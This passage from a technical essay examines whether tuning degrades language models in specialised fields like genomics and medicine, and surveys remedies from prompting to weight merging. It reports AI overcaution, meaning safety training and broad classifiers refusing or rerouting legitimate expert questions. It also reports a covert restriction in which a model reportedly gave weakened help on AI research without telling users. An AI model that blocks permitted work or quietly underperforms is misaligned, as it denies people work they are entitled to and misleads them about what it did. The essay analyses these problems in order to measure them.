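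Law and medicine provide some evidence on the other side. In *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), reinforcement learning consistently beat supervised tuning at translating legal texts. The paper also cites Med-RLVR, a 2025 project in which reinforcement learning was 8 points more accurate than supervised tuning on medical questions unlike those in the training data. Both results concern models trained for the field in question, not general chat tuning. Hou and colleagues' work also raises the question of whether supervised tuning had as many examples to learn from.

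## Testing safety training as the cause

In the gene study, BioMistral-7B returned an empty reply to every prompt, with or without worked examples, and Llama's base model did so for nearly every zero-shot prompt. Wysocka and colleagues attribute the empty replies to "safety mechanisms applied during pre-training", citing the paper that introduced BioMistral. They also see them as a possible sign that neither model knows about human gene pathways.

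Safety measures can block an answer that a model could otherwise give, so they are a separate explanation from missing knowledge. If safety training produced the empty replies, they should have come from Llama's tuned version, but that version replied to every prompt.

### What safety training the models had

Meta describes safety work on Llama 3 almost entirely in connection with the tuned versions. These went through supervised tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety, and Meta's testers tried to provoke harmful answers from them. In a post published with the models, Meta (2024) lists one precaution taken before tuning, which was to leave out sources known to contain a lot of personal information about private individuals. That precaution seems unlikely to stop a base model from answering a syllogism about genes.

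BioMistral probably had even less safety training. In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) further trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 on about 1.47 million documents from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. According to Mistral AI, the model they started from "does not have any moderation mechanisms". Labrak and colleagues write in their ethics statement that BioMistral has no mechanisms for dealing with harmful content either, and they mention preference training only as future work. Wysocka and colleagues nevertheless cite this paper for the safety mechanisms.

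Mistral AI tuned the original model on public conversation datasets, and some of those conversations may have included refusals. But a model that learned to refuse from conversations would presumably refuse in words.

BioMistral's published test scores don't show whether it tends to return empty replies. Labrak and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, and took the most likely one. This method always records an answer, even if the model would have produced nothing when left to write freely.

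The scores count against the idea that BioMistral lacked biological knowledge. With three worked examples, it averaged 51.7 per cent on nine of the ten medical tests, compared with 48.9 for the original model it was trained from. On the tenth, PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, it scored only 37.6 per cent, compared with the original model's 72.2. After supervised tuning of both models on the tests' own training questions, BioMistral scored 77.5 per cent on PubMedQA and the original model 75.7. The further training on papers seems to have disrupted how BioMistral answered that kind of question without removing the knowledge it needed.

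### Which models returned nothing

The study contains better evidence about the empty replies than the two cases its authors discuss. It comes from the runs of Task 1 with irrelevant premises added. The published figures average these with the run that had none added, so a little arithmetic gives the average for the longer prompts alone. The table shows the share of replies that contained any text:

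| Model | Zero-shot, nothing added | Zero-shot, premises added | Few-shot, nothing added | Few-shot, premises added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, base | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-7b, base | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Each of the four other tuned models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

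All three base models returned some empty replies, and none of the four ordinary tuned models did. BioMistral was the only model with a tuned ancestor to return any, but its developers last trained it on plain text, as with a base model. The safety explanation fits Mistral's base model particularly badly. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* notes that the model has no moderation mechanisms because it is a base model, yet it returned nothing for 78 per cent of the longer zero-shot prompts. Those prompts were longer because they included extra premises, which did not make them more dangerous.

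The worked examples in Task 1 mention infectious disease and the life cycle of HIV, and those in Task 2 add influenza and SARS coronaviruses. A mechanism triggered by risky biology should have reacted more strongly to prompts containing these examples. Instead, the share of non-empty replies from Llama's base model rose from 0.03 to 0.69 in Task 1 and from 0.02 to 0.87 in Task 2.

### Simpler explanations for an empty reply

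The most likely explanation is that the model produced an end-of-text token early. Language models learn to produce this special token at the end of a document, and the software stops generating when it appears. Labrak and colleagues put one after each document they trained BioMistral on. The zero-shot prompt in the gene study ends with a complete sentence, the conclusion of the argument, and nothing in it indicates that more text should follow, so a model trained to continue documents may treat it as finished. Wysocka and colleagues removed special symbols from the replies before scoring them, so a reply containing only an end-of-text token would have become empty.

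The end-of-text token can cause empty replies without being very likely, because the researchers always took the most likely token. If it had a probability of 20 per cent and no other token had more than 15, the reply would be empty every time. If they had sampled at random from the same probabilities, four replies in five would have contained some text. This also explains why examples helped Llama's base model, since the solved arguments in the few-shot prompt are evidence that the text continues.

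A missing chat template could have had a similar effect on BioMistral. The study applied templates to the "instruction models" but lists BioMistral as "domain-specific", so it is unclear whether BioMistral received one. Without a template, it would have had no marker to prompt a reply. Llama's base model has no chat template, so a missing template can't explain both models' results.

Padding is another possibility. The researchers ran prompts in batches of 20, and software usually pads the shorter prompts in a batch with meaningless tokens to make them all the same length. If these tokens come after the prompt instead of before it, the model has to continue from them and may produce nothing useful. But the longest prompt in a batch normally needs no padding, so at least 5 per cent of prompts should have escaped the problem. Llama's base model replied to only 3 per cent in Task 1 and 2 per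 cent in Task 2. Padding would also have had to affect the base version but not the tuned version, which was run with the same settings. It might have contributed, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

Anyone with the released code and a suitable graphics card could decide between these explanations:

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Early end-of-text token | Record the most likely first tokens before removing special symbols | The end-of-text token comes first |
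| Missing chat template | Run BioMistral with and without its parent's template | Replies appear only with the template |
| Padding | Run each prompt alone instead of in a batch | Replies appear |
| Safety mechanism | Replace genes and pathways with household nouns, keeping the wording | The model answers about furniture but not about genes |

The investigation should start with the record of first tokens. That record alone can't rule out a safety mechanism, which could in principle work by making the end-of-text token more likely. But if that token is just as likely after a syllogism about furniture, neither safety training nor the unfamiliar domain is needed to explain the empty replies.

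### Telling four outcomes apart in a log

Wysocka and colleagues ran BioMistral and Llama on their own computer, so their requests and the models' replies didn't pass through a company's safety filter. Commercial models often have one, so an empty reply may come from the filter rather than the model. A safety filter is usually a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or responses and flags the ones that may be harmful.

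A test of a commercial model therefore needs to distinguish at least these outcomes:

| Outcome | Text in the reply | Other evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Written refusal | The model declines, often with a reason | Normally none beyond the text |
| Empty reply | None | An immediate end-of-text token, with no sign of a filter |
| Off-task reply | Text that doesn't attempt the task, such as a copy of the prompt | A normal ending |
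| Filter intervention | None, an unfinished answer, or an answer from another model | A policy category, a different model's name or an error code |

With Claude models, a tester could easily confuse the second outcome with the fourth. In an example from *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, the reply to a blocked request has no content and zero output tokens, but the server reports success instead of an error. The only signs of the block are a stop reason of "refusal" and a field naming the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". A benchmark program that saves only the text would record an empty reply like BioMistral's, and one that only counts errors would miss the block.

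Other filters leave different traces. When Mistral AI's custom guardrails block a request, the developer gets a 403 error. If a Claude filter interrupts a streamed answer, the log will contain a fragment that looks like a very poor answer, which Anthropic advises developers to discard.

If the developer has set up a fallback, a second model answers the blocked request and the reply looks normal. A tester who doesn't check the log for the model's name will record the second model's score as the first's. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the second model without the marker that shows a handover. The log still includes the model's name, so a tester should record it for every reply, not just the first in a conversation.

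Written refusals also need care to identify. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals by the model itself as ordinary text. But in a billing guide for one of its models, Anthropic gives them the same "refusal" stop reason as a filter's block, and tells developers to check the policy category, which can be blank, to see which classifier was responsible. Searching the text for words like "cannot" would wrongly count "the conclusion cannot be established from these premises" as a refusal, though it is an attempt at the task.

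By this scheme, the gene study's tuned models show no sign of safety training. None of the response types Wysocka and colleagues describe is a written refusal, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's "nice logical puzzle" reply, though non-compliant, is very unlike one.

### When models refuse legitimate questions

Safety training does make models refuse harmless requests in other settings. Meta acknowledged in 2024 that Llama 2 sometimes did this, and explained that large language models tend to over-generalise. In its example, a model that learns not to answer "How do I kill my neighbor?" also refuses "How do I kill a computer program?" XSTest, a set of test prompts from 2023, uses similar harmless questions. For Llama 3, Meta added training examples that show the difference between such requests. It reports that the new models are "significantly less likely" to refuse wrongly, but neither its post nor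 its model card gives a rate.

Experts might suffer more from this than other users, because their questions use words that also appear in requests the model is supposed to refuse. A toxicologist asks about lethal doses, a criminal lawyer about how a fraud worked, and a security engineer about how an attacker got in. These questions are harder to tell apart from harmful ones than in the computer program example, because a harmful request might have exactly the same wording.

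To test whether safety training has this effect in a particular field, researchers would need harmless questions written by people who work in it, and equally harmless questions on everyday subjects. They would train two copies of a model, one with the safety examples and one without, and compare how often each refuses. They could then calculate a version of the gap difference by subtracting the increase in refusals on the everyday questions from the increase on the specialised ones. The test also needs some clearly harmful requests, because a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions. Olmo 3 would suit this experiment because its safety data is public and could be left out of training.

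A base model is a poor substitute for the copy tuned without safety examples, because it also lacks instruction tuning and may fail to answer for reasons unrelated to refusal.

### Filters that hand questions to another model

A filter can make a model look poor at a specialised subject even if the model's training has done no harm. The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5", the announcement, describes classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. At launch this applied to most requests about biology and chemistry.

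Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of a filter from the effect of training. Instruction tuning can't explain a difference between them on biology questions, because both have had the same tuning.

Anthropic's reported results for Mythos 5 are hard to reconcile with a general failure of tuned models in genomics. The model worked for over a week, mostly on its own, with data on millions of cells from 138 animal species. It designed and trained a smaller model to identify cells that do the same job in distantly related species, and the smaller model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. In another test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. They did better than specialised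 protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Neither result includes a comparison with a base version, so tuning might still have made the model somewhat worse. But a biologist who asked Fable 5 similar questions at launch would mostly have received answers from Opus 4.8, and might have drawn the wrong conclusion about Fable.

One reported restriction would leave none of the traces in the table above. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that when Fable 5 detected work on developing frontier language models, it neither switched to Opus 4.8 nor notified the user. Fortune (2026) describes this as a covert limit on using the model for AI research, and reports that Anthropic walked it back after a backlash from researchers and developers. In a log, deliberately weakened help looks the same as help from a model that isn't good at the subject, and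 only a comparison with an unrestricted version could show the difference.

The later rules are more transparent. A narrow set of tasks in language-model development now triggers a visible switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1. The affected areas of biology include virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. Claude Opus 5 now answers many of the blocked biology questions. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a paper attached to a harmless question can also cause the switch.

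### How often filters stop harmless work

In Anthropic's early data, the filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes requests the filters were right to stop, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, so biologists can't use it to estimate how often the filters would interrupt them. If biologists accounted for 1 per cent of sessions, the filters could interrupt all of their sessions and the average could still be below 5 per cent.

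A filter's accuracy on a test set can mislead in a similar way. For its own moderation system, Mistral AI reports a precision of between 0.8 and 1.0, depending on the policy, and a recall of between 0.7 and 1.0. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the policy, and recall is the share of violations that the system catches. If $h$ is the share of harmful requests, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless requests that the filter flags, then

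$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,h}{r\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

Suppose half the items in a test set are harmful, and take the lowest figures, a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.7. Then $f$ is 0.175, so the filter flags more than one in six harmless requests. If only one real request in a thousand is harmful, the same filter's precision falls to about 0.004, and over 99 per cent of the requests it flags are harmless. This is only an illustration, because Mistral AI doesn't give the make-up of its test set with these figures. But it suggests that a university laboratory, where hardly anyone has bad intentions, should expect most of its blocked requests to be legitimate.

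What counts as a false positive is also unclear. Anthropic charges customers for some requests that it blocks before any output, including biology requests. It says these are the categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. But it also warns in the same documentation that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger the biology filter, and it describes the safeguards as intentionally broad on its help page. These statements could both be true if the filter is meant to catch dual-use questions, which could serve either research or an attack. A legitimate virologist's question would then count as a correct detection, even though the virologist still doesn't get Fable's answer.

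Complaints began soon after the launch. Silicon Canals reported that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic confirmed that it was working to reduce false positives in biology. These reactions show that people noticed the problem, but not how many of working scientists' questions were blocked.

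### Why developers accept the cost

Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and promised to narrow them later. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and partly because the models had become better at real laboratory problems. The virus-shell test illustrates the difficulty, since the skill it measures could help design a gene therapy or a dangerous virus.

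Without a broad filter, Anthropic might have restricted access to the model rather than release it unfiltered. In April 2026 it had released its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Even for a biologist, getting Fable 5 for most subjects and an Opus model for biology is better than having no access. Anthropic also argues that an answer from Opus is much better than a refusal. That seems right for many questions, but less so for a researcher who needs the stronger model's abilities and is paying for them.

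Access schemes for verified experts are meant to reduce this problem. A filter uses only the text of a request, but an access scheme can also take into account who is asking and where they work. At the June launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards to its existing partners in Project Glasswing, the programme for defenders. It also announced a biology programme that would give a small number of researchers from life-science organisations access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. People doing legitimate defensive security work can apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program, which covers the Opus models.

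These schemes reach few of the people affected. According to the help page, which includes information from September 2026, Anthropic still plans to consider wider access for dual-use biology and cyberdefence, and will give eligibility details later. A biologist outside the early programme who gets a weak answer from Fable 5 or 5.1 should check which model wrote it before blaming Fable's training.

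## Choosing a remedy

If the log rules out both a filter and a stand-in model, the failure comes from either the model or the tester's prompt. Remedies range from adding a line to the prompt to further training on billions of words. It makes sense to try the easiest ones first, partly because the results help identify the cause. If adding a sample answer to the prompt produces usable replies, the model didn't need to learn more about the field.

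### Clearer prompts and worked examples

The easiest remedy is to state the required form exactly and give an example answer. The order of the prompt matters too. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of models on multiple-choice case histories from medical journals, and three older medical models produced nothing comprehensible. Their developers had trained them with a fixed layout, so the researchers moved the patient's case to the end of the prompt. Two of the three, Meditron-7B and PMC-Llama-7B, still got fewer than 5 per cent of the cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right. Guessing would have done better, so these two probably still had trouble with the form of the answer.

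Worked examples show a model both the form of an answer and what counts as a right one. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues, 2026) compares worked examples with several other remedies on 14 medical tasks in Italian, such as finding drug names in leaflets, filling in case report forms and answering exam questions. The study used the base and tuned versions of three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough that a hospital could run them itself.

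Without examples, all three base models scored zero. Four examples raised the base models' average by 16.3 points and the tuned models' by 4.6, but the tuned version still scored higher in every pair: 18.4 against 9.1 for Gemma, 17.0 against 14.8 for Llama and 33.8 against 25.0 for Qwen. A gap difference can't be calculated from these scores because there were no everyday tasks for comparison, but they show no sign that tuning made the models worse at specialised work.

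Examples also make a model slower, because they lengthen its input. Running time rose by 53 per cent on average, and from 64 to 173 seconds for Qwen's tuned version. Examples can also help one model and harm another, as they did with Llama-3's base and tuned versions on the gene syllogisms.

A prompt can also supply missing knowledge. Ferrazzi and colleagues asked the same 125 exam questions with and without a relevant passage from experts. The passage raised the score of the tuned version of Qwen from 36.0 to 76.0 per cent. Fine-tuning on similar questions, without the passage, raised it only to 47.2 per cent. A hospital's search system would seldom find a passage so relevant, so 40 points is probably close to the most this remedy can add.

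### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding makes it impossible for a model to answer in the wrong form. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and rules out all the others. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, a token $t$ in $A$ gets the new probability

$$P'(t) = \frac{P(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} P(s)}$$

Suppose a model's reply has a 90 per cent probability of starting with "The", 4 per cent with "B" and 1 per cent with "A". If the software permits only the two letters, the probability of "B" rises to 80 per cent. The reply will have the right form, but it will not show that the two letters had a combined probability of only 5 per cent before the restriction. Every reply complies under this method, so the compliance rate does not measure whether the model followed the instruction. Recording the total probability of the permitted tokens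 before the restriction would preserve some of that information.

In the Italian tests, constrained decoding alone raised the average score by 4.8 points, examples alone raised it by 10.4, and both together by 13.2. (The text of the paper gives the first two figures as 3.8 and 9.4, but its tables support the higher ones.) Constrained decoding had no significant effect on running time. These are the scores of the tuned models on two of the tasks:

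| Model and task | Neither | Four examples | Constrained decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, exam questions | 37.6 | 32.0 | 32.4 | 37.2 |
| Llama, exam questions | 42.8 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, exam questions | 56.0 | 44.4 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma, claims and premises | 4.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama, claims and premises | 7.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen, claims and premises | 11.2 | 54.5 | 11.4 | 54.9 |

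Including examples in the prompt lowered all three models' scores on exam questions. Qwen lost 11.6 points, but constrained decoding more than reversed the loss, so the examples had probably disrupted the format of its answers rather than its choice of option. Llama's loss persisted even when its answers were correctly formatted, although a difference of 7 points on 250 answers could be due to chance.

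The other task was to mark the claims and premises in a clinical text. Constrained decoding alone didn't help, because a model can fill in a template perfectly and still misjudge what the annotators count as a premise. Examples show what they count, and on their own they helped Qwen and Gemma. Adding constrained decoding to the examples improved Gemma by nearly as much again, and Llama barely improved until it had both.

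### Reasoning before the answer

Forcing a model to begin with its answer also stops it from working the answer out first. For hard questions, it is better to let the model write freely and then give its answer on a labelled last line that a program can read. If the program needs a strict format, the software can constrain only that line.

In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning before answering helped a lot when the language was less familiar. They gave models the same medical questions in English and Swedish. Some of the smaller models scored up to 12.4 percentage points lower in Swedish when they answered directly, but no model lost more than 2.7 points when it reasoned first. Because the questions were the same, neither the subject nor the difficulty can explain the larger gap. The models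 evidently had much of the medical knowledge they needed to answer in Swedish but couldn't use it in a single step.

Reasoning before answering does not always help. In *To Adapt or not to Adapt*, Domingo-Aldama, De La Iglesia and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write an argument about each option without stating the answer, then asked it to choose one in a second prompt. Its scores rose by 2 to 4 points on three English medical tests, hardly changed on a fourth, PubMedQA, and fell slightly on two tests in Spanish. Reasoning also takes longer, and a low limit on response length can cut a model off before it answers.

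### Fine-tuning on the field's own tasks

When prompts aren't enough, a developer can train the model further on examples of the tasks it will do, paired with the right answers. This is instruction tuning again, with a narrower set of instructions. Ferrazzi and colleagues used 5,506 examples and a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a much smaller set of adjustments to add to them. Training took about two hours per model on one graphics processor.

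Fine-tuning improved scores much more than prompting did. Qwen's chat-tuned version scored 24.2 with a plain prompt, 36.8 with examples and constrained decoding, and 63.9 after fine-tuning. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored only 54.7 with four examples in its prompt. In all three families, fine-tuning the chat-tuned version gave a better result than fine-tuning the base version, by 0.9 points for Gemma, 9.1 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. One would expect the opposite if chat tuning made models rigid in specialised fields.

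These scores are for new items from the datasets used in training. The researchers also tested the best model from each family on six medical datasets that they had kept out of training. The table compares them with the same models before training, prompted with examples and constrained decoding. Each figure is an average over three datasets:

| Model | Exam questions, prompting | Exam questions, after training | Finding medical terms, prompting | Finding medical terms, after training |
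|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama | 29.6 | 29.5 | 18.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen | 41.9 | 34.0 | 24.6 | 44.6 |

Training made the models much better at finding terms, even in psychiatric records, where they had to find cognitive symptoms, a category they had not been trained on. It did not improve Gemma's or Llama's scores on exam questions, which were only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Qwen got worse on all three sets of questions. Some of Qwen's loss may be due to the format of its answers, since the trained models were tested without examples or constrained decoding.

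Fine-tuning may have mainly taught the models how annotators mark a text. The scoring for terms requires an exact match, so a model can identify a symptom correctly and still fail by including an extra word. Exam questions depend more on medical knowledge, and a few thousand examples add little of that. The larger Qwen model, with only four examples, averaged 61.7 over the six datasets, far above any of the small models.

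An older result shows why it matters which test a developer reports. In *Exploring the effectiveness of instruction tuning in biomedical language processing*, Rohanian, Nouriborji and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on about 200,000 medical instructions. Accuracy rose from 37.2 to 89.5 per cent on MedNLI, where the task is to judge whether one clinical sentence follows from another. The starting score was close to chance for a task with three possible answers, and the training data included MedNLI's own training items. The gain is useful to anyone who needs that task, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a new one. Scores fell on all five tests of finding biomedical terms when the researchers added many more medical questions to the training data.

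### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining is meant to add knowledge. The developer resumes training the model to predict the next token, this time on raw text from the field, such as research papers and clinical notes. This takes far more text than fine-tuning. *Thesis Proposal* (Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini, 2026) plans to compare the two on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, using 2.4 billion words for continued pretraining and 4 million for instruction tuning. It estimates that continued pretraining needs about 600 times as much compute as instruction tuning, and that training on worked reasoning needs about 11 times as much.

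In the Italian study, continued pretraining on about 406 million words before fine-tuning gave a lower average score than fine-tuning alone for five of the six models. The exception was Gemma's tuned version, whose average rose from 56.8 to 59.4. The amount of text may have been too small, since *Thesis Proposal* cites evidence that the benefits level off only after more than 2 billion tokens.

Domingo-Aldama and colleagues trained on about 26 billion words of medical text in English and about a billion in Spanish. They started from the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and mixed general instructions into the medical text to preserve the model's ability to follow them. They then merged the result with a version trained on medical instructions. On CareQA, a set of healthcare exam questions in both languages, the English model beat Llama 3.1 by 2.1 points and the Spanish one by 4.7. The larger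 gain from less text in Spanish would make sense if Llama's original pretraining had already included most of the useful English material and much less of the Spanish.

### Medical models against the models they came from

Most of the evidence suggests that a hospital should test the general model first, although many developers have released medical models that it could download.

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. They call the general models "base models", though several are chat models. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits the medical model can make the general model look worse than it is. On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical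 model was significantly better in 26.7 per cent of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7 per cent, and tied in 16.7 per cent.

Some of these tests, like BioMistral's own, recorded the most probable option letter, so they don't measure compliance. Fine-tuning both models in each pair on the test's own training data changed the results little. The medical models then did 1.6 per cent better on average on questions of medical knowledge, and no better on clinical notes.

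Dorfner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and the journal version, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), adds that the medical models were more prone to hallucination. On a test about information missing from a patient's records, OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama 3, scored 1.6 per cent, while Meta's tuned Llama 3 of the same size scored 56.3. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, they scored 30.0 and 64.3 per cent respectively, but the versions with 70 billion parameters were almost level, at 74.1 and 74.6.

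The researchers suggest that larger models forget less during medical training, but the models' different starting points may also be a reason. According to Jeong and colleagues' list of parent models, OpenBioLLM-70B came from Meta's tuned model, whereas OpenBioLLM-8B came from the base model. The smaller medical model therefore never had Meta's chat tuning, so the comparison measures the effect of lacking it as well as that of medical training. If the missing chat tuning accounts for much of the 34-point gap, then general chat tuning helped considerably with medical cases.

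Medical training can also damage instruction following. Domingo-Aldama and colleagues asked models to answer with a single letter and counted even an added full stop as a failure. Llama 3 complied 85.9 per cent of the time. All its medical variants did markedly worse, and some never complied. Llama 3.1 and its medical variants all complied consistently, so the damage isn't inevitable.

But a simple format test can miss it. Aloe-Beta, one of the medical models that passed, matched Llama 3.1 on the medical questions in MMLU. When the researchers told each model to summarise the question before answering it and to keep the answer options in the summary, Aloe-Beta often left them out, and its score fell to 45 points below Llama's. Its developers had trained it on worked solutions that began with a summary, which may explain the omissions.

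Medical models have no consistent advantage in other languages either. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compared them with their general counterparts in 12 languages, and *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested them on real patient records. *HealMed* (2026), which covers nine languages, found that machine-translated questions gave different results from expert-reviewed ones. According to *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), specialisation doesn't reliably make a model more or less steady when someone rewords a question.

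Some evidence favours specialised models. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, reviewers compared a medical model of 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o at extracting information from clinical text. They preferred the medical model for factual accuracy 35 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 24 per cent. The researchers were testing their own model, but expert review can pick up qualities that multiple-choice tests miss, so the result deserves some weight. However, GPT-4o is now an old model. *Medicine*, a June 2026 news report by Dennstädt, describes a study in which newer general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat two commercial medical tools that many doctors use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

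### The cost in general ability

A model that improves in one field often gets worse elsewhere, as Qwen3-1.7B did after plain fine-tuning on finance, medicine or law. In *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, the researchers reduced this loss with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a specialised copy of itself. For finance, they first train the copy, called the teacher, on questions about financial reports. Ordinary training gives every token in a right answer the same weight, including the many that the original model would have predicted anyway. Here, part of the training uses the weight

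$$w_t = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{\ell_t}{\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the original model gave to token $t$, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average of this over the answer, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a token with three times the average loss gets a weight of 2, and one with half the average gets 0.75. Another term penalises the teacher for favouring tokens that the original model considers very unlikely.

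In the second stage, a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, writes its own answers. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. The student therefore gets guidance on its own text, including its mistakes, and is less likely to change in other respects.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Finance score | General average | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.2 | 57.8 | none |
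| Plain fine-tuning | 61.5 | 50.4 | 1.0 |
| Self-distillation | 59.5 | 55.2 | 1.7 |

Self-distillation scored 2.0 points lower than plain fine-tuning in finance but preserved 4.8 points of general ability that plain fine-tuning lost. Most of that general-ability benefit came from the second stage, since the general average reached 53.6 even when the teacher was an ordinary fine-tuned copy. The results in medicine and law were similar.

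The untrained model's general average is 57.8, 58.1 and 59.3 in the three fields, although the model and the tests should be the same, so differences of a point or so may mean little. The general tests also cover knowledge and common sense, not instruction following. Aloe-Beta's trouble with summaries would hardly have shown up in them, so a developer who cares about instruction following needs to measure it separately before and after training.

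### Adding the tuning back

A developer who wants to add knowledge by continued pretraining can start from either the tuned model or the base model. Training the tuned model on raw text tends to weaken its ability to follow instructions. Training the base model avoids this, but the result then needs instruction tuning, and companies such as Meta don't publish their tuning data.

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, get round this with subtraction. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights in a model, the difference between the published tuned and base versions is a record of what tuning changed. They add this difference to the base model after its continued pretraining:

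$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{updated base}} + (\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the tuned one, tuning added 0.03. If continued pretraining moves the base model's weight to 0.46, adding the same 0.03 gives a new weight of 0.49. Repeating this for all of the model's billions of weights takes very little computing and no instruction data.

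The researchers tried it on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of recent news. IFEval again measures instruction following, and the two columns for GSM8K differ only in how strict the scoring is about the form of the answer:

| Model | IFEval | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tuned model | 53.4 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| Tuned model trained on news | 41.0 | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| Updated base plus the difference | 57.8 | 49.5 | 73.2 |

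Training the tuned model directly on news lowered its IFEval score by 12 points, while adding the difference to the updated base gave a higher score than the original's. The strict GSM8K score fell by a third, but the looser one hardly changed, so the new model could still do the arithmetic but presented the answer in the expected format less often, a problem that the IFEval score did not show.

The method assumes that the changes from tuning and from the new text don't interfere. That seems to have been roughly true for news, which resembles ordinary pretraining text. Training on a billion tokens of gene sequences or laboratory codes might change the weights in ways that fit less well with the old tuning. The method also requires the weights of both the base and the tuned version, which rules out most commercial models.

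Several variants use the same idea. According to *GIFT* (2026), a method called Shadow-FT trains the base model on a task and adds the resulting change to the tuned model. Arithmetically, this is the same sum in a different order. *GIFT*'s own method is meant to make the two changes more compatible by weighting each token in the base model's training according to the tuned model's confidence in it.

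Another option is to add back only part of the difference. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) multiplies it by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the tuned model. The idea came from an earlier experiment by Fleshman and Van Durme, in which a partly tuned model did better at answering questions without examples. They took this as a sign that tuning degrades some knowledge from pretraining. The same procedure could help test the claim about specialised domains. If tuning did more harm there, the best value of $\lambda$ should be lower for questions about genes than for equally difficult questions about everyday subjects.

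### Matching the remedy to the failure

The table starts with what a tester can see in the replies. Its last column lists what to try if the cheaper remedy has not worked.

| Observed failure | Try first | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the wrong form | A sample answer in the prompt, or constrained decoding | Fine-tuning on answers in the required form |
| Long reasoning with no final answer | A higher length limit and a labelled last line | Constrained decoding of the last line only |
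| Worse replies with worked examples than without | No examples, or examples with constrained decoding | Another tuned model |
| Right form, but labels that break the field's conventions | A few worked examples | Fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled items |
| Right form, but wrong facts | Relevant text in the prompt, or a newer general model | Continued pretraining, mainly where the original training text was thin |
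| A specialist model that ignores instructions | The general model it came from | Adding back the weight difference, or retraining with general instructions mixed in |

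## Checking a model before expert use

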